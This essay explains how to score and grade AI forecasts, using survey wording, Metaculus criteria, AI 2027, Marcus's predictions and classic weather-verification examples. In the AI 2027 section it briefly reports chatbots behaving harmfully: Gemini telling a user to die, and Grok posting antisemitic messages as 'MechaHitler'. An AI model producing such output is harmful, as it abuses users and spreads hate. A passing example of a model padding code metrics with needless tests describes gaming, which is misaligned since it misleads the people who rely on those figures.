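Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

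An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Respondents may have pictured different things, such as a set of separate tests for tasks and a world without human surgeons for occupations.

If machines reach both milestones in 2080, the first forecast will have been 33 years too early and the second 36 years too late, although both came from the same population of researchers. Quoting only one forecast can make AI researchers look like optimists or pessimists, depending on which one.

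Both questions are also hard to date because they are about when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Companies might take years to build and test a machine for every occupation, and the date when this first became possible would remain a matter of opinion.

### A definition that aged

Precise criteria can also drift away from what people mean. In 2020, Metaculus opened a question about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system would have to do four things:

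- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

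These were reasonable signs of generality at the time. But the Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and developers now train language models on so much internet text that hardly any leading model could meet the limit on SAT exams in its training data. In August 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger still listed this milestone as pending, 13 months after AI had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than the SAT.

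People often cite the question's forecast as a date for general AI. The question could resolve much later than the date they have in mind, because resolution depends partly on whether anyone runs an old video game under the stated conditions. Even a forecaster who understood AI progress perfectly could therefore be years off.

### Disputed items in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives figures for many of its predictions, but grading some of the others depends on how a single word is interpreted. The scenario describes AI models in late 2025 as "frequently updated" with new training. The AI Futures Project graded this as correct, noting that several versions of OpenAI's GPT were probably continuations of the same base model and that releases had become more frequent. One reader gave it a B or B minus, taking "frequently" to mean that a model would train on the latest news every day or week. The prediction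 had come true by the end of 2025 under the project's interpretation, but under the reader's it still had not when the project published its grades.

The scenario also predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. A footnote in the scenario excluded incidents that users provoked, but it did not address cases like this one, which users had only partly provoked. The project called the incident a potential counterexample and left open how far it should count.

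The authors had doubts about their survey of public awareness. One reader argued that the survey was more trustworthy than the authors' impression of growing awareness, because that impression came from the unusual people they talk to. One author agreed that people who knew nothing else should trust the survey, but suggested also looking at other measures, such as how many members of Congress discuss catastrophic risks from AI. That might well be a better measure, but choosing it after seeing the survey result would give the forecast a second chance.

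### Scoring against a range of dates

When a forecast's wording is already fixed, the grader can score it against both the earliest and the latest dates that a reasonable reader could defend. Greenblatt took the middle of Amodei's range, 4.5 months, as the forecast, which gives a date in late July 2025. If the event is AI writing 90% of all merged code at Anthropic, the earliest date is May 2026 and the latest is the end of September 2026. The forecast was then 9 to 14 months too early, with a pace multiplier between 0.24 and 0.33. Across that whole range, progress took at least three times as long as Amodei expected.

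The same method can compare two forecasters. In October 2025, Greenblatt expected this milestone to come 9 to 15 months after the date of Amodei's forecast. The middle of that range is March 2026, which is about 2 to 7 months too early, depending on which date is used for the milestone. Greenblatt was closer than Amodei on either date, but had seven more months of evidence.

To check whether the uncertainty affects such a ranking, a grader can find the halfway point between two forecasts that each name a single date. The later forecast is closer if the event happens after that point. Here the halfway point is mid-November 2025, well before May 2026, so the event's exact date doesn't affect the ranking. It would matter if the grader also accepted the reading that includes one-off scripts, because AI may have reached 90% on that reading before mid-November. The grader should then report that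 the ranking depends on the reading.

The score of a probabilistic forecast also depends on how the forecast is read. Greenblatt interpreted Amodei's words as roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.12 if that happened and 0.42 if it didn't. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way, so Amodei does better than chance if some teams had reached 90% by the deadline and that was enough, and worse if the forecast was about the whole company.

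### When the measurement is uncertain too

Weather forecasters also have to grade against an uncertain truth. Wind blows some rain past the gauge, and radar only infers rain from echoes. If the measurement errors average zero and are unrelated to the forecast errors, then on average

squared error against the measurement = squared error against the truth + variance of the measurement error

Suppose one forecaster is typically off by 3 mm, another by 4 mm, and the gauge by 2 mm. The gauge's error raises their average squared errors from 9 and 16 to 13 and 20. The order stays the same, but the first forecaster's skill relative to the second falls from 0.44 to 0.35, so a noisy gauge makes good forecasters look less skilful than they are.

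Anthropic's figures also have measurement errors. The company says its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the lines not credited to Claude include files that no person wrote by hand. Suppose in May 2026 Claude wrote 82% of merged lines, automatic tools produced 10%, and people wrote 8%. Without the automatic lines, Claude's share would be 82 out of 90, or 91%. On that count, AI would have passed 90% by May rather than some time before the end of September.

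The weather formula doesn't cover this kind of error. Gauge errors can partly cancel over thousands of days, but a choice about automatic files moves the date in one direction and applies to every month. A disputed definition is worse, because a forecaster can choose the interpretation after seeing the result. Reporting the whole range is safer than averaging over it.

### Fixing the wording beforehand

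Forecasters can avoid most of these disputes with a few steps before the outcome is known:

1. Write down several measurable versions of the claim, from the narrowest reading to the broadest.
2. Give each version its own date or probability.
3. Name the source of the data, and a second source in case the first one stops publishing.
4. Name a judge with no stake in the result, and say what the judge should do about cases the rules didn't foresee.

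Amodei could have spared the grader from guessing what he meant by giving two probabilities, one that AI would write 90% of the lines merged at Anthropic in September 2025 and another that it would write 90% of the code in an industry survey. If he meant only Anthropic, he might have said 60% and 5%. Neither event happened, so his Brier scores would have been 0.36 and 0.0025. If he meant the whole industry, he might have said 60% for both and scored 0.36 on each.

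Greenblatt's own rule shows how much detail even one version needs. It counts the kind of code that employees write or might otherwise have written, measured by what they add to the company's codebases. It excludes AI-generated training data and, probably, one-off scripts. But it includes code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as web pages for viewing experiments, so AI's share of code can rise without AI taking over any existing work.

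Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the figure in something like a system card, the technical report that comes with a new model, and to explain how it was measured. Amodei's remarks were too imprecise to settle the question. In September 2025 he put Claude's share at "70, 80, 90%", a range that runs from a clear miss to a hit.

### Resolving on a technicality

The main objection to precise criteria is that they can settle a question on a detail nobody cared about. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accuses prediction markets and Metaculus of "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". For example, a model could fail the Metaculus question because its training data included too many SAT exams. A company could also push the AI-written share of its code above 90% by having a model produce thousands of lines of unnecessary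 tests.

Question writers can avoid these results by keeping the wording loose and trusting a judge to interpret it, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's interpretation as well as the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim has a 90% chance of coming true on one reading and a 10% chance on another, and that the judge has an 80% chance of choosing the first. The best forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A reader who sees only the 74% can't tell whether the forecaster is unsure about AI or about which reading the judge will choose.

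A grader can instead keep two grades, one based on the written criteria and one from a panel that judges whether the event people cared about has happened. The grade based on the written criteria should decide any prize or ranking, because a forecaster can't argue with it afterwards. When the two grades differ, the criteria need rewriting before the next round, as the Metaculus question's do.

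## Forecasts that come true but miss the trend

A clearly worded forecast can come true and still mislead readers about how fast AI is advancing. This can happen when forecasters predict only that nothing unusual will occur, or set a target so low that progress much faster than they expected also meets it. A forecaster can also be right about a trend but wrong about who would drive it, and the grader must then decide how much credit to give.

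### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results in one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
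| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley made 95 errors, compared with 51 for that baseline, so by squared error his skill relative to it is 1 − 95/51, or −0.86.

Gilbert addressed this by leaving out the 2,680 easy cases, which gives the threat score that hydrologists use for floods. Finley scores 0.228, with 28 hits in the remaining 123 cases, while always forecasting "no" scores 0. Random forecasts issued as often as Finley's would have produced about 1.8 hits by luck, so Gilbert subtracted these from the numerator and denominator, which lowers Finley's score to 0.216.

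The same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed what is now called the true skill statistic, the share of tornadoes caught minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523, and always forecasting "no" again scores 0. But quiet periods were 54 times as common as tornadoes, so one extra hit makes up for about 54 false alarms. If Finley had forecast 1,000 tornadoes and caught 45 of the 51, his Peirce score would have risen to 0.535, while his threat score would have fallen to 0.045. A grader who switches to Peirce's score to stop giving credit for easy negatives may therefore reward people who raise the alarm constantly.

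### Lists of things AI would not do

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, published 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*. Most concerned things that AI would not do or problems that would persist. He had high confidence in 17, medium confidence in six and low confidence in two. At the end of the year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but gave no count for the other eight.

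Many of Marcus's 17 predictions were safe. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI systems would still make things up, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. He also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive in 2025. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of that year, but few others expected AGI so soon. Even *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year. If well-informed people had given the 17 predictions an average probability of 95%, they would have expected about 16 to come true.

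One of Marcus's readers made a similar point by rewriting the list as an optimist would. The reader changed "No AGI this year" to "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!", and the same events would have confirmed both versions.

The threat score can't distinguish risky predictions that something won't happen from safe ones. A list made up only of such predictions can't have any hits, so it scores 0 if any of the events happens and has no score if none do. A better method is to compare each probability with a baseline probability from the same date. Suppose informed people give "no AGI in 2025" a 97% chance and a sceptic gives it 99%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the sceptic's Brier score is better than the baseline by 0.0008. On a harder question, where informed people say 70% and the sceptic says 90%, the sceptic's score is better by 0.08 if the sceptic is right, a hundred times as much, and worse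 by 0.32 if the sceptic is wrong.

By that standard, Marcus deserves most credit for predicting that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The prediction included a specific number, and people who expected rapid progress had reason to disagree with it. Taylor graded it correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, judging that AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task but not any four of the tasks. Marcus had also predicted that in 2024 GPT-5 would either not be released or be disappointing. It was not released that year, although many people had expected it to be.

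Other risky forecasts did worse. Marcus thought that 2025 "could well be" the year valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose by two thirds between April and October. In his list for 2026, he calls 2025 the year of the "peak bubble" and adds that valuations may rise before they fall, which no single year's valuations could refute.

The list was also a poor guide to later progress. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid AI progress in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months after Schmidt made it, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Marcus could be right about nearly every flaw that would remain in 2025 and still underestimate how much AI would achieve despite them.

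*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a larger assessment by davegoldblatt, has the same limitation. It used two AI models to grade 2,218 claims that Marcus had published since 2022. His claims about specific technical faults scored best. In a discussion copied on frontpage, readers objected that no person had checked the verdicts. One also noted that each claim seemed to be graded separately, and suggested linking related claims so that a true one would count for less when Marcus had used it to support a false one. The grade would then better reflect how well he understood the trend, but someone would have to decide which claims support which.

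Negative forecasts can score badly. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines another prominent critic of AI. In November 2024, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Zitron had predicted against a strong trend, so a grader who used "the trend continues" as the baseline would have penalized him heavily.

### Targets that faster progress also meets

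A forecast of "at least X by date Y" comes true however far the result overshoots X. According to Todd, *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year. If the scenario had said "at least $38 billion", a grader would have recorded a hit but not the size of the overshoot.

Suppose that in December 2025 AI can complete programming tasks that take a person two hours. Forecaster D expects this time horizon to double every 12 months and predicts that it will reach at least eight hours by December 2027. Instead, it doubles every six months, reaching eight hours in December 2026, a year early, and 32 hours by the deadline. D's forecast counts as a hit, although the time horizon doubled twice as fast as D expected.

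To score the growth rate, the grader counts doublings:

doublings per year = log₂(final value / starting value) / years

The horizon actually doubled log₂(32/2)/2, or 2, times a year, and D's forecast implies 1 doubling a year. If the horizon had been doubling every eight months before December 2025, a trend baseline would have predicted 1.5 doublings a year. D's error is 1 and the baseline's is 0.5, so D's skill relative to the trend is 1 − 1/0.5, or −1. Relative to "no change", which has an error of 2, D's skill is 0.5. D was right that the horizon would grow, but extending the old trend would have given a more accurate forecast.

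The grader also needs to know what D expected. Someone who expected a horizon of about eight hours and someone who expected 32 but wanted to be safe could both have written "at least eight hours." Forecasters can prevent this confusion by giving a central estimate and a doubling time along with the target. Ryan Greenblatt did so in a forecast that Taylor collected. He expected the length of tasks that AI completes half the time to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. A grader can start checking that doubling time long before 2028.

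However, growth rates estimated from short records are unreliable. If the horizon appears to double twice in a year, but the starting and final values could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true doubling time could be anywhere from 3.8 to 14.5 months. D's forecast of 12 months would still be possible. After four years at the same apparent speed, the range narrows to 5.2 to 7 months, which rules out D's forecast.

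When several things drive growth, an error in forecasting one can hide an error in forecasting another. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* cites an audit by Nathan Delisle that checked each driver's growth rate in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay separately. If a forecaster expects computing power to grow fourfold and efficiency twofold, but the reverse happens, the combined forecast of eightfold growth is still exactly right. It will become wrong as soon as either driver's growth rate changes.

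### The right trend with the wrong company

In 2024, the State of AI Report predicted, "Strong results from Apple's on-device research accelerate momentum around personal on-device AI." On-device AI runs on a phone or laptop instead of in a data centre. According to the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple*, the momentum came, but small open models and rival assistants drove it. Apple repeatedly delayed its new version of Siri and in January 2026 agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to power it. The forecasters had treated Apple's research papers as evidence that it could build a leading product.

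The *State of AI Report* graded the prediction a miss, although its own definition of a partial includes "the right trend through the wrong actor". The miss is defensible because the prediction was about the effect of Apple's research. If partials earn half credit, grading it a partial would have raised that year's score from 60% to 65%. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, an outside review of the report, agreed with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that its authors could have got away with claiming seven correct predictions out of ten instead of five. Counting that year's two partials as hits would give seven.

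Whichever grade is fairer, neither a miss nor half a point shows which part of the prediction failed. Suppose three forecasters each make ten predictions about which technology will grow and which company will lead it, and the grader gives half a point for each correct part:

| Forecaster | Trend right | Company right | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| G | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
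| H | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |

F's forecasts are useful to a school deciding which technology to teach, but an investor who relied on them to buy shares would have picked the wrong company every time.

The logarithmic score can separate the two parts without changing the total. Suppose the authors had given an 80% chance that on-device AI would gain momentum, and a 40% chance that, if it did, Apple's research would be a main cause. The outcome was momentum without Apple, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Its score is

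ln(0.48) = ln(0.8) + ln(0.6) = −0.22 − 0.51 = −0.73

About 70% of the penalty comes from the part about Apple. The authors similarly thought that the prediction "collapses two forecasts into one" and that predicting who will make something happen is much harder than predicting what will happen.

Separate scores bring back the problem of easy predictions, because "momentum" is vague and on-device AI was already improving in 2024. The grader should choose a measure of the trend beforehand, such as the share of new phones that can run a model of a given quality, and compare the forecast with a continuation of past growth.

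### Grading only after something dramatic

Reporters and the public usually wait until something dramatic has happened to ask who saw a trend coming. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, warn that grading forecasts only in extreme cases is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when events are hard to predict. An earlier version (2015) points out that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

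Suppose a sudden leap in AI has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. An honest forecaster says 10% every year and an alarmist says 90%. Over ten years there is one leap:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The year of the leap | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| The nine other years together | 0.09 | 7.29 |
| All ten years | 0.90 | 7.30 |

A grader who looks only at the year of the leap will conclude that the alarmist understood AI and the honest forecaster didn't.

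The same selection makes good forecasts look too cautious even when nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. Managers who check the forecasts only on such days will usually find them too low, because those are the days when demand is unusually high. The forecasts could still be perfectly calibrated over the whole year.

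Reviews of AI forecasts can have this problem too. Taylor graded predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. Todd's review in October 2026, after a run of breakthroughs in mathematics, found that almost everyone had underestimated it. The two reviews covered different periods and people. Taylor also warns that people who make striking short-term predictions probably expect more of AI than others do.

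One forecast in Taylor's collection looks different depending on when someone grades it. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, while a 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025. But OpenAI published its solution to such a problem nine months after McLau's deadline, decades earlier than the typical AI researcher had expected. Someone looking back in September 2026 would have had good reason to credit McLau with seeing it coming. To tell whether McLau understood the trend or expects leaps in general, a grader would also need McLau's forecasts of leaps that never came.

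This limits what slope scoring can achieve. If graders check growth rates only after a year of unusually fast progress, the forecasters who predicted the fastest growth will win, and after a slow year the sceptics will. Hoga and Lehmann attribute both the forecaster's dilemma and the incentive to name early dates to giving some outcomes more weight than others.

Graders can still give more weight to the subjects they care about most. A question about a sudden leap could count three times as much as an ordinary one, if the grader sets the weight beforehand and scores the question whether or not the leap happens. The score remains proper because the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. The alarmist's penalty for each of the nine quiet years would then triple.

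### Late, but with the right growth rate

Suppose forecaster E also wrote about the time horizon in December 2025, and correctly expected it to double every six months. But E thought it was already three hours, when it was really two. The table compares E's forecast with D's:

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed starting value | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Forecast doubling time (actual: 6 months) | 12 months | 6 months |
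| Forecast for December 2027 (actual: 32 hours) | At least 8 hours | At least 48 hours |
| Result at the deadline | Hit | Miss |
| When AI reached the target | 12 months early | 3.5 months late |
| Same curve in December 2029 (actual: 512 hours) | 32 hours | 768 hours |

E's forecast is much more useful than D's for planning for 2029, even though grading only by the deadline favors D. By 2029, E's curve is 1.5 times too high, while D's is 16 times too low. E's timing error also stays at 3.5 months for as long as the horizon keeps doubling every six months, whereas D's grows from one year in 2027 to two years in 2029. A grader can use this to test a forecaster's claim to have been wrong only about timing. If the growth rate was right, later forecasts from the same curve will miss by about the same number of months.

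Taylor's collection includes a real forecast that may belong with E's. At the end of 2024, soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, a commentator who writes as teortaxesTex predicted that models "effectively" at o3's level could fit into 256 GB of memory by the third quarter of 2025, and expected the Chinese company DeepSeek to release one. Taylor judged the forecast "False, but close", because DeepSeek's V3.1 scored worse than o3, and V3.2, which scored about the same, came out in the fourth quarter. The forecast allowed about nine months and V3.2 took between nine and 12, so the pace multiplier on benchmark scores was at least 0.75. One date is not enough to tell whether DeepSeek was progressing as fast as teortaxesTex expected from a slightly lower starting point, or up to a quarter more slowly.
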